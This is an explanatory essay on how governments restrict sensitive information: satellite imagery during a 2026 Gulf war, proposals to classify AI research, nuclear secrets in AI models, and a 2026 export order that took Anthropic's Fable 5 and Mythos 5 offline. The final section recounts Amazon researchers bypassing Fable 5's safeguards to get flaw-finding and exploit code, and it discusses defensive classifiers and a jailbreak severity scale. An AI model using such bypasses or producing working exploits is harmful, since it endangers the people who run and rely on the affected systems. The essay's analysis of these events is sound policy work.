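On 6 March Planet began delaying the release of new images of the Gulf states and nearby conflict zones by four days. It soon extended the delay to 14 days and added Iran. A spokesperson said the change was "not the result of a directive or requirement from any government", according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*. Vantor, formerly part of Maxar, supplies sharper images. It limited who could order new pictures or buy old ones of areas where allied forces were operating, and also said the decision was its own. But Breaking Defense's *Nowhere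 to hide* (2026) cites three industry sources who said officials had quietly urged companies to hold images back. Both accounts could be true, since a company can choose to do what a large customer suggests.

The government's role became public on 4 April, when Planet told customers that Washington had asked all satellite imagery providers to "voluntarily implement an indefinite withhold of imagery" in the region. Planet withheld pictures taken since about 9 March, and said it would release some case by case for urgent needs or in the public interest. Vantor said it had received no explicit request. The companies had commercial reasons to cooperate, because both hold contracts with US intelligence agencies, and Planet's defence and intelligence business had grown by more than 50 percent in a year.

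Officials may have preferred a request because an order would have been harder to use. Under the 2020 rule, they could not have issued an order to a Tier 1 company. CJR notes that the government had also promised to limit such orders to the smallest area and shortest time necessary, whereas the request covered much of the Middle East and had no end date. An order might also have led to the first court case on shutter control.

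Outside experts disputed how much of this secrecy was about protecting troops. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, told CJR that adversaries should not have commercial images for targeting, but that a two-week delay already solved that problem. He suspected the indefinite hold had more to do with avoiding embarrassing revelations. His point about timing is persuasive for ships, aircraft and troops, which move, but weaker for buildings and fixed radars, because an old picture can still help an enemy aim or show whether an earlier strike worked.

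Planet later restored about 250,000 images, which showed damage at nearly 800 Iranian military sites, according to Israel National News' *Satellite photos show scope of damage to Iran*. Restrictions on images of Israel, Lebanon, Iraq and Gaza remained in July, according to LB.ua's *BBC* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the BBC's reporting. Abdel-Ghani (2026) writes in *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes*, an account of a New York Times opinion video, that by November the restrictions covered wide areas of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon, including places where US forces were not officially stationed. By then, the House Intelligence Committee had asked for a plan to regulate satellite companies that hold government contracts.

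### Asking Europe

The US government also tried to restrict images that it had no power to license. On 26 May 2026 it asked the European Union to delay releasing data on part of the Gulf of Oman from Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2, two sets of satellites whose images are free to everyone. The EU governments, which own the satellites, agreed on 13 July and formally ordered a 24-hour delay, according to the Council of the EU's *Decisión (PESC) 2026/1716 del Consejo* (2026).

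The EU later withdrew the decision from its official journal. In October the investigative group Bellingcat reported similar delays over Gaza, Israel, part of the West Bank and several seas. Some had begun on 28 March, two months before the American request about the Gulf of Oman. The European Commission then confirmed that restrictions existed but would not name the places, according to Libnanews' *Satellite images* (2026). Sentinel-2's sharpest images have a resolution of 10 metres, which is too coarse to show a vehicle clearly but can reveal large ships and destroyed neighbourhoods.

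### What licensing achieved

From 1999 to 2014, the US government used licensing to keep American companies from selling the sharpest satellite images they could have produced, while its own satellites presumably captured more detail. It is hard to say how long this kept such images from other countries, because foreign companies were also improving their satellites.

It also helped create an industry that the government could influence. In 2022 officials encouraged American companies to publish pictures of Russian forces in Ukraine. Officials could share these pictures with allies without revealing what spy satellites could do. In 2026 they could ask the same companies to hold pictures back. If Congress had kept the business closed to Americans, customers would probably have bought more from France and Russia, and the government would have had fewer companies to ask.

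That influence did little to keep images from Iran. In May 2026, CJR found no evidence that Iranian forces had used pictures from any American vendor, and Iran had other sources. It had bought a Chinese-built satellite in September 2024 and used it to watch US bases, according to leaked Iranian military documents described in Business Today's *From Silicon Valley to orbit*. China's foreign ministry called reports linking its commercial satellites to Iranian strikes untrue. In May 2026 the United States imposed sanctions on several suppliers, including Chang Guang, the Chinese company that runs the network the satellite originally belonged to, but Iran already had the satellite. The American restrictions may still have denied Iran more frequent coverage, but it is unclear from the public record how much difference that made.

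Journalists and businesses also found substitutes. Airbus charged them a few hundred dollars or less for a single picture. SpaceNews' *European imaging companies step in to fill warzone gap* reported that energy traders, insurers and shipping firms were turning to European suppliers. The Washington Post checked pictures released by Iran against older Planet images and European data, and counted 217 damaged or destroyed structures at 15 US military sites. Recent American pictures would have let the reporters assess the damage more precisely.

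The 2020 rule was written for cases where a foreign company already sells an equivalent image. Restricting the American seller then mostly moves the sale abroad, and the same problem arises when foreign AI models can replace restricted American ones. But a particular buyer may not be able to get the substitute quickly, and a delay of a few days can matter in a war. The government's 2026 requests sought that delay, and American companies complied largely because the government was also an important customer.

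## Proposals to classify AI research

American companies need a licence to photograph the Earth from orbit, but not to develop better ways of training AI models. The idea that the government might classify such research reached a wide audience in July 2024, when the investor Marc Andreessen said officials had told him they could do it.

### Andreessen's account

On a podcast explaining why they were endorsing Donald Trump for president, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run a technology venture capital firm, described a conversation about AI with Biden administration officials. TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was 'very scared' after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024) dates Andreessen's meetings with the administration to May 2024. The two had argued that AI is essentially mathematics, so regulating the technology instead of its uses would mean banning some mathematics. According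 to Fortune, Andreessen said the officials replied, "verbatim", that "we classified whole entire areas of physics in the nuclear era" and the research vanished. He said they added that they could do the same to any area of mathematics that seemed to lead in a bad direction.

Horowitz remembered a milder answer, in which an official claimed the power to restrict AI models but did not threaten to use it. In The Innermost Loop's *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz* (2026), he said he had told the official that restricting models amounted to outlawing mathematics. The official replied, "Yes, we can do that", and added that the government had done it with nuclear physics in the 1940s and that some of the work was still secret. Neither man named the official.

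In December 2024 Andreessen made a broader claim on a podcast hosted by the journalist Bari Weiss, saying that officials had planned to limit AI to a few large companies under government control and had warned his firm not to fund start-ups. Weiss later asked Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, about this. "I don't think it's true, I don't know what he's referencing," Altman said, according to Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*. He said he had met officials alongside other companies and had never heard anything like it. Weiss had not asked him about classifying mathematics, so his denial concerned only the alleged plan for a few protected companies.

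David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, endorsed Andreessen's account in March 2026, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), an advocacy group's site. But Sacks was an investor who had backed Trump in 2024, so his support adds little independent evidence. Andreessen also had a political interest in the story. He gave at least $4.5 million to groups supporting Trump, according to *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump* in The Free Press, an outlet in which he was a small early investor.

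An official probably compared AI to nuclear physics, since two people who were present agree on this. The comparison was historically weak, because Restricted Data covered weapons and nuclear materials, and foreign scientists went on making the same discoveries. It was also legally doubtful, because the secrecy of the 1940s rested on a statute that covered only atomic energy. The Biden administration's main AI order, which Trump later revoked, required developers to report on their largest training runs but did not make their research secret.

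### The case for secrecy

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a much fuller case for secrecy in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays he published in June 2024. He wanted AI companies to protect their model weights and, more urgently, their "algorithmic secrets", the technical advances that let them train better models. A rival that learns a more efficient training method can use it in every later training run, with its own chips and data, whereas stolen weights give it a copy of one model. The rival also doesn't have to break into a computer to learn the method, because an employee can explain it in a conversation.

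Aschenbrenner tried to estimate what such methods were worth. He assumed that better algorithms make training about 3.2 times more efficient each year (half an order of magnitude), so a developer with the latest methods could match the previous year's result with about a third of the computing. The advantage would be tenfold after two years and a hundredfold after four. He guessed that US export controls on advanced chips had roughly tripled the cost of computing for Chinese companies. On these figures, a Chinese company that learned one year's worth of American methods would fully offset that increase.

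He also thought companies could keep the methods secret. Thousands of people had access to them in 2024, but he estimated that only dozens at each company needed to know the details of a particular breakthrough. Trading firms already protect strategies that an employee could give away in an hour. He wanted much stricter measures to guard against a determined foreign intelligence service: security clearances, secure rooms for all research staff, constant monitoring and limits on employees' freedom to leave. He thought this would require the government, which can vet people intensively and imprison those who leak.

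Such measures would slow research, and a company that adopted them alone would fall behind its competitors. Aschenbrenner argued that if every company accepted, say, a 10 percent slowdown, the country would still gain by keeping its lead over China. That is a reasonable argument for a common rule, but it assumes the rule would preserve most of the lead. His main historical example gives it little support. He credited Fermi's unpublished graphite measurement with ruining the German bomb project, but the German reports suggest the Army rejected graphite mainly because it could not get a pure enough supply.

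Mark and Scher also worry about smaller groups, such as terrorists. As methods improve, a developer needs fewer specialized chips to train a model with a given ability, so controlling chips alone gradually becomes less effective. They therefore pair a licensing system, which would stop companies from releasing dangerous models, with a classification system, which would stop researchers from publishing findings that help others build them. They call both policies sound but do not say that governments should put them first.

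### Why methods are hard to keep secret

Much of the knowledge is already public. Aschenbrenner acknowledges that until about 2022 researchers published nearly everything, including the basic method of training a large model on internet text. Mark and Scher note that the algorithms in use are similar or identical to those taught in graduate courses. Classification could keep only later improvements secret, and foreign researchers who know the earlier work are well placed to find these themselves.

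One such case came soon after the essays. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, without publishing the training method. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, with a paper explaining how it had used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of training on the output of OpenAI's models, so this may not have been a purely independent discovery. Still, withholding the method gained OpenAI only about four months, compared with the three years that GCHQ had public-key encryption to itself.

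Researchers who change jobs also take their knowledge with them. Aschenbrenner had heard that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, emailed nearly everyone named on the paper for Google's Gemini model to offer them senior positions. A secrecy law could forbid researchers to share what they knew, but it would be difficult to enforce once they had moved abroad. Requiring security clearances would exclude many foreign researchers at AI companies, because clearances normally require US citizenship. Those who lost their jobs might well take their knowledge to a foreign competitor. Google DeepMind also does much of its research in London, so the United States would need British cooperation, much as it needed Australia's over SILEX.

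The hardest part of classifying AI research may be defining what is secret. Congress could define Restricted Data by its subject because few people outside the nuclear field needed to know how to design a bomb. But the same training method can improve a model that translates documents, one that looks for new drugs and one that breaks into computers. A law covering only methods that make training much more efficient, say by a factor of two, would miss smaller improvements that together exceed that threshold. Ten changes that each raise efficiency by 12 percent, for example, multiply to a factor of about 3.1. If the law covered small improvements too, it would apply to a large share of ordinary work in computer science.

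Even formal classification does not prevent leaks. Mark and Scher recount that in 2023 the FBI arrested Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guardsman, after secret documents about the war in Ukraine spread through Discord chat rooms. He had the clearance that AI researchers would need under Aschenbrenner's plan.

### A cheaper training method under existing law

Suppose a private American laboratory spends $300 million on computing to train a model, then finds a method that achieves the same result for $100 million. The laboratory paid for the research itself. Officials learn about the discovery and want to keep it from China.

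Officials could first try to classify a private laboratory's AI method under Executive Order 13526, but the order covers only information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced by or for the government. A method that the laboratory developed for itself does not qualify. If the laboratory had developed the method under a defence contract, officials probably could classify it, although the order bars them from classifying basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security.

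The Restricted Data rules would not cover a general method for training AI models, because such a method is not a nuclear subject, even if someone might later use a model to study weapons.

A secrecy order could cover a training method if the laboratory that developed it applied for a patent. But the laboratory would have little reason to apply, because the Patent Office normally publishes applications after 18 months, and it would be hard to prove that a competitor had copied the method inside a private data centre.

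Export control comes closest to classification. A private laboratory's unpublished AI method can count as technology under the Export Administration Regulations. The Commerce Department could add the method to its list of controlled items and require the laboratory to get a licence before sending it to China or explaining it to a Chinese citizen on its staff. But the laboratory could still publish the method, which would generally take it outside the rules.

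Officials could therefore slow the method's spread abroad if the laboratory wanted to keep it secret, but they would have no clear power to stop the laboratory from publishing it. They might turn to the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct supplies to national defence and collect information from industry. President Biden relied on it for his AI order. Mark and Scher think a president could perhaps use the act to make companies report large training runs or give government customers priority, but not to classify research, because Congress wrote it to secure supplies rather than to restrict knowledge.

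Recent Supreme Court decisions make such creative readings riskier. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court required clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a question of major economic or political importance. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' own interpretations of ambiguous laws. Mark and Scher conclude that a system for classifying AI research would need a new statute.

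### Testing a new secrecy law

Suppose Congress passed a law classifying any unpublished method that at least halves the computing needed to train a frontier model. Classification would not by itself stop a laboratory from publishing such a method. The government would have to ask a court for an order blocking publication, and that order would be a prior restraint.

Mark and Scher would apply a test from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, under which the government must show that publication will "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. They attribute this wording to the Supreme Court's unsigned opinion, but it comes from a separate opinion by Justice Potter Stewart. The Court said only that the government carried a heavy burden and had not met it. Stewart's wording has nevertheless become the usual way to describe that burden, and the trial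 judge in the *Progressive* case used it.

The government could probably show that the damage would be irreparable, because nobody can withdraw a method once other people have read it. It would struggle to show that the damage would be direct, because a foreign developer would still need chips, data and skilled staff to train a model with the method, and someone would then have to use that model to cause harm. The harm would not be immediate either, since training alone could take months. The government would also have to explain why the harm was certain, when the same method might mostly help companies build cheaper office software.

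Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that no one had demonstrated AI's destructive potential, whereas the government had direct evidence of what nuclear weapons could do. Evidence that AI models can cause serious harm would strengthen the government's case, but a judge would still ask whether publishing a particular method would lead to that harm. A narrower law might do better if it covered findings such as a quick way to remove the safeguards from a widely downloaded model that could help design a virus, since the harm might follow within days and require very little further work.

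Whether the law survived a First Amendment challenge would also depend on who wanted to publish. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment clearly protects university research, and that courts might give somewhat less protection to company research. Congress could exempt universities to make the law easier to defend, but academics could then publish the same methods if they discovered them independently.

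The government could instead let the laboratory publish and then prosecute it. This would avoid a prior restraint, but the method would already be public. Prosecutors in secrecy cases also risk revealing more secrets in court, which is one reason agencies often deal with leaks through internal discipline.

### Why licensing releases is easier to defend

Under a licensing system, a company would have to show that a model was safe before offering it to customers or letting people download it. Mark and Scher doubt that model weights are speech, which is partly why they expect courts to accept licensing more readily than a ban on publishing research. Engineers read and discuss training algorithms, but they don't communicate ideas through a model's billions of learned numbers. Mark and Scher compare weights to object code, which they say the appeals court in Bernstein's case left unprotected.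 They overstate the decision, but the comparison is still reasonable.

Even if weights or a model's output do count as speech, the government would not always have to meet the Pentagon Papers test. Courts allow some licensing systems that affect speech, as long as the system has safeguards:

- clear standards for granting or refusing a licence;
- a prompt decision;
- a right to challenge a refusal in court; and
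- a burden on the government to justify the refusal.

The encryption export rules lacked most of these, so a new licensing law could avoid the faults that the judges found in Bernstein's case.

A court would then examine the law less strictly if it was "content-neutral", meaning that it did not single out particular topics or views. Such a law has to be substantially related to an important government interest, which is a fairly easy standard to meet. Mark and Scher argue that safety tests could qualify as content-neutral because they check for dangerous conduct, such as a model seeking power or helping with an attack. Courts have often upheld software regulation on similar grounds, including in the prosecution of an engineer for exporting nuclear simulation software.

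A court could disagree, because testers mostly judge a language model by the text it produces, and a rule against instructions for making biological weapons is plainly about content. The government would then have to meet a much stricter standard by showing that the rule was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Even this standard does not require proof of immediate harm. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching designated terrorist groups how to resolve conflicts peacefully, without requiring evidence that the groups were about to attack.

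Mark and Scher see administrative delay as the greater obstacle to licensing. An agency writing a major rule may need up to 90 days for White House review, 30 to 60 days for public comment and another 90 days for a second review. That is seven or eight months, not counting drafting, and AI companies may have released several new models by then. Congress could exempt the agency from some of these steps.

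The larger weakness of licensing is that it would not protect the cheaper training method, which the laboratory could publish without releasing a model. Courts are more likely to accept licensing, but it would not cover the knowledge that Aschenbrenner most wanted to keep secret.

### When a model knows nuclear secrets

The born secret doctrine may already apply to AI models that work out part of a nuclear weapon design, whose output could be secret as soon as they produce it. Zhang and Henderson argue that this could happen even if a model had learned only from public sources, because the government took the same view of Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb.

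The proposals distinguish between models by how people access them. A company that keeps its model on its own computers can filter the answers, so perhaps only the answers would be Restricted Data. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove such filters. If people could retrieve secret nuclear information from it, the weights themselves might be born secret, or at least the part that held the information. The company could then break the law by releasing the model, and it could never get all the copies back.

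Zhang and Henderson think a court would be quite likely to find a developer liable if its model gave out such information. Their argument about the Act's intent requirement is less convincing. They suggest that a company's warnings could show it had reason to expect harm to the United States, and cite Anthropic's October 2024 statement that models were getting substantially closer to posing real nuclear and other risks. But a company that gave a warning and tried to prevent the harm would have a good defence, and punishing it for the warning would encourage other companies to keep quiet. The government could more easily ask a court to stop a release.

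The Act may also limit what states can do. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers answerable for mass casualties from nuclear and other weapons created with their models, but the governor vetoed it. Zhang and Henderson argue that federal law might have overridden the nuclear part of such a bill, because Congress may have left no room for states to regulate nuclear secrets.

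### Why testing needs people with clearances

A company can check whether its model repeats what is in a nuclear engineering textbook, but it cannot fully check for secrets because it does not know what they are. If an engineer without a clearance asks a model how to shape a bomb component and gets a detailed answer, that answer might be wrong, correct but already public, or correct and secret. Only someone who knows the real design can tell which, and that person cannot explain the result to the engineer without revealing part of the secret.

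Testing also carries a legal risk. If the model's answer was correct and secret, the engineer who tested it has Restricted Data on an ordinary office computer, and might break the law by sending the transcript to colleagues for a second opinion. A cautious company might stop asking hard questions and so know less about its own model.

The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that looks after US nuclear weapons, has the experts and secure computers needed to test AI models for nuclear risks. In April 2024 it began testing Anthropic's Claude models for these risks in a classified setting. That October, President Biden signed a national security memorandum directing the Energy Department to develop a way to test AI models quickly for nuclear risks, using Restricted Data where necessary. OpenAI said in January 2025 that some of its researchers had security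 clearances and would advise the national laboratories on nuclear uses of AI.

In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it had built a filter with the agency and the Energy Department's laboratories. Government experts gave the company a list of warning signs that it could use outside a secure room. Anthropic used the list to train the filter, a classifier that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into harmless and worrying ones. It should allow a student's question about how a reactor works but flag a request for help with a weapon. Anthropic reported that the filter sorted about 96 percent of conversations correctly in preliminary tests. The company began using it on Claude and offered to share the approach with other developers.

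This arrangement let the government use secret knowledge without disclosing it. Anthropic had good reason to agree, because nuclear weapons advice is of almost no use to its ordinary customers. But the filter works only while a company runs the model on its own computers. It would not protect an open-weight model, and a mistake in releasing one is permanent.

Zhang and Henderson also warn that private conversations with officials may work for a few large companies but not for the many smaller ones that will eventually build equally capable models. They want the government to publish clear thresholds and a regular way to request a test. They say the tests should cover open-weight models and also AI systems that do research on their own, since such a system might reconstruct a secret by combining public papers with its own calculations.

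Restricting information may no longer be the right approach if ordinary people can use models to work out nuclear secrets. Governments could instead put more effort into guarding nuclear materials. This would be a sensible fallback for nuclear weapons, but it would do much less against a model that can break into computers, because an attacker would need access to the model but no scarce materials.

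## The June 2026 export order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not offer its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Two months later the company released a successor with new safeguards. Three days after that, the US government used export controls to force the successor offline.

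### Project Glasswing

On 7 April Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software. They were to use it to find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers had a comparable tool. Anthropic called the programme Project Glasswing and committed up to $100 million of free use to it.

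Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in a few weeks of testing, the model had found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a common video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. Developers had fixed all of the flaws described here before Anthropic published the details.

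By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and the company was adding about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other AI companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

Anthropic chose the partners and set their security requirements. It discussed the model with US officials but made the decision itself. Some later accounts, including an overview on the legal news site Mondaq, call the April model Mythos 5, the name of a different model that Anthropic released in June.

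### Three days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer, and only a small number of Glasswing partners could use it. Fable 5 was for everyone, so Anthropic trained it to refuse dangerous requests and added classifiers to block help with hacking. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months before the release, the company had considered no existing safeguards good enough. As late as 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had either.

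Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers helped the company attack the model's safeguards for thousands of hours. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities at once. Anthropic had warned that people would probably find narrower jailbreaks.

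Researchers at Amazon soon got past the safeguards and had Fable 5 identify several software flaws. In one case, the model wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. It is unclear whether Amazon was testing on its own initiative. Fortune (2026) cites a Politico source who said officials had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. It also cites an unconfirmed Semafor report that the government suspected a China-linked group had already used the method.

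Officials spent hours early on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, an official told Axios. A source at Anthropic said the government telephoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" but giving no further details (Axios, *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Anthropic argued that the bypass was simple and that other available models could do the same things. Officials replied that it unlocked dangerous abilities, according to Fortune (2026).

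A letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. It immediately barred any foreign national from using either model without a licence and threatened Anthropic with criminal charges if it disobeyed, according to a Bloomberg article summarized in PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Mondaq and others place the 90-minute deadline in this letter, but Axios reports that it was given in the phone call more than four hours earlier. That evening, Anthropic announced that it was shutting off both models for all customers worldwide.

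### "Is informed" letters

The Commerce Department usually controls an export by publishing a rule that lists the item and the destinations. It can also write privately to tell one company that it needs a licence for particular transactions, in what lawyers call an "is informed" letter. The letter needs no public notice and can take effect the same day. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department has often sent such letters to makers of chips and chip-making equipment about particular customers in China, and has often followed them with public restrictions. Nvidia received such a letter in 2025.

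The government did not publish Lutnick's letter, but journalists and lawyers obtained its contents. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two legal grounds:

- a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security; and
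- a regulation that lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Reuters reported that Lutnick wrote that Chinese and Russian military intelligence officers might exploit the models, and *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) repeated the report. Yet his order also covered Canadians, Britons and Anthropic's foreign engineers in California. An essay for the Harvard Law Review found this odd, because the regulation concerns a short list of countries, and noted that Lutnick had not explained which military intelligence uses the models made possible. The department could have answered that a Chinese agency can easily open an account through a third country, so blocking only Chinese users would achieve little. That would be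 a reasonable argument for a broad rule, but the regulation does not obviously permit one.

The more serious legal difficulty was whether anyone had exported anything. Fable 5's users send requests and receive answers, while the model's weights stay on computers that Anthropic controls. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software over the internet is not an export as long as they receive no source code or technology, and those opinions were still on its website in June 2026. Members of Congress had also introduced a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have that power.

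The law defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and Mayer Brown also doubts that a model fits this definition. Lutnick did not name the other item. Even the Biden administration's January 2025 rule to control the export of model weights, which the Trump administration declined to enforce, did not cover a customer's use of a model. Officials may have had a narrower theory in mind, that the model's answers could themselves be dangerous technical information. Working code for an attack on a power company, for example, is at least closer to what export law normally covers than a translated email is.

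Before the letter's contents were known, Lawfare wrote that export law gave the government at least a plausible framework. The 2018 Act gives the department wide discretion over new technologies, but the government would have had to explain to a judge why its own published advice on remote access was wrong.

### Why everyone lost access

Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. Their location would not have been a good substitute. Suppose a bank in Texas pays for its staff to use Fable 5. Under export rules, an Indian engineer there on a temporary work visa is a foreign national, while her colleague with a green card is not. An American employee on a business trip to Paris is also free to use the model. Blocking every connection from abroad would have shut out the American but not the Indian engineer, and Anthropic could have faced prosecution for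 her use.

Anthropic could have asked customers to prove their citizenship, but that would have taken time to set up, and the order applied immediately. Anthropic would also have had to rely on businesses to control which employees used their accounts. It later changed its privacy policy to say that it might collect data on citizenship and nationality, according to Mondaq. Foreigners could have used Anthropic's older models, which the order did not affect, as they had used Netscape's weaker browser in the 1990s, but the company could not tell which customers were foreign.

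Officials probably wanted the worldwide shutdown. In the talks and the phone call that Friday, they had asked Anthropic to take the models down, and the restriction on foreigners appeared only in the letter. No statute clearly allowed the government to recall a commercial AI model, and Executive Order 14409, which President Trump had issued ten days earlier, provided only for a voluntary review of new models. But export law allowed officials to restrict foreigners' access, and because Anthropic could not separate foreign users from other users, the restriction had the effect of a recall.

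### Customers and the Legion lawsuit

Anthropic's other models kept working, so most customers could switch to a less capable one. Security staff who had started using the new models to find and repair flaws lost access to them, and CEPA, a Washington policy institute, argued that the order had hurt the defenders it was supposed to help. Law firms began warning multinational clients that they might have to decide which employees could use an AI tool based on citizenship rather than job. Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, told companies to consider internal checks on their users' nationality.

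Allied governments learned that their citizens could lose an American model overnight. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence institute RUSI, argues that this will push them to develop their own models or rely on open-weight ones, many of them Chinese. Several countries already had such plans, so the order's effect is hard to judge. European leaders met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and President Trump at the G7 summit in France a few days after the order but, according to RUSI, did not discuss it.

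On 23 June, an Anthropic customer called Legion LegalTech sued the government in Washington, DC, asking a judge to cancel the order. Legion, a company in San Jose, California, makes software that drafts court documents, and some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported the filing, in which Legion said the order had done its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it called integral to its platform, and argued that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers under the 2018 Act.

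The legal argument was stronger than the claim of harm. Fable 5 had been on the market for only three days when Anthropic withdrew it, and a judge might have asked why Legion could not go back to the model it had used the week before.

Legion voluntarily dropped the case after the government lifted the order, as Sawicki reported on 7 July in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (2026). Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had been about "whether a federal agency can shut off commercial AI infrastructure without warning" (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026). Anthropic had the most to gain from a ruling but had chosen to negotiate. The government withdrew the order before a court could rule, as it had with the 1978 secrecy orders on encryption inventors, so its claim to control remote use of a model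 remains untested.

### What Anthropic changed

The government restored access in stages, starting with Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards. On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, exempting certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Fable 5 stayed offline. This sequence makes sense if officials were mainly worried about who was using the models. They could read a list of the Mythos 5 partners, which at this stage were all US organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure, whereas almost anybody could open a Fable 5 account.

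On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. In a letter that Reuters saw and DW described, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to actively look for security risks and address them.

The main technical change was a new classifier that, by the company's measurements, blocks the method Amazon reported in more than 99 percent of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so customers got back a slightly less useful product. The company says that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, one part of the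 department thought highly of the safeguards whose failure had led another part to act.

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others it began to draft a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. The draft scores each one on four points:

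- how much it lets a user do beyond what existing tools allow;
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little work it takes to turn it into a real attack; and
- how easily other people could find it.

Amazon's method would score low on the first point if, as Anthropic says, weaker models could do the same work. Such a scale might have given both sides something more definite to argue about on 12 June, when one called the report minor and the other called it dangerous. But AI companies are writing the scale, and they have an interest in low scores.

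Some control remained after the order ended. Mythos 5 no longer needed a licence, but Anthropic said on 30 June that it was still coordinating with the government before restoring access for its other Glasswing partners, including the foreign ones. Anthropic kept Mythos more restricted than Fable when it updated both models in September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that anyone can use Fable 5.1, while Mythos 5.1 remains limited to vetted partners.

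### How strong was the case for the order?

Officials had good reason to take the Amazon report seriously. Anthropic had said in April that attacks using such a model could severely damage economies and public safety, and Fable 5's safeguards were all that separated it from Mythos 5. A narrow bypass might have been the first step towards a broader one, and waiting for thorough tests could have given a foreign intelligence service several more days to use the bypass. A shutdown could be reversed, unlike a successful attack on a hospital or a power company. Mayer Brown criticizes the legal reasoning but accepts that the public evidence about these models gave the government a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence.

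The evidence that emerged afterwards mostly supports Anthropic's view of the bypass. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could all identify the flaws in Amazon's report. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the one piece of attack code. Under the rule for commercial satellites, an equivalent foreign product would have freed the American company from most restrictions. But these tests covered only what Amazon had got Fable 5 to do, and do not show that a Chinese model could match Mythos 5 in general. Anthropic also had an interest in the results because it wanted its product back, and the government has not published evidence of its own.

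Nationality was a poor indicator of who would misuse the model. An American criminal could have used the same bypass, and a Canadian hospital's security team had a good reason to use the model. The order reduced the risk from Americans as well as foreigners only because Anthropic could not comply with it as written. If the company had been able to verify users' nationality, the flaw would have stayed open to more than 300 million people in the United States.

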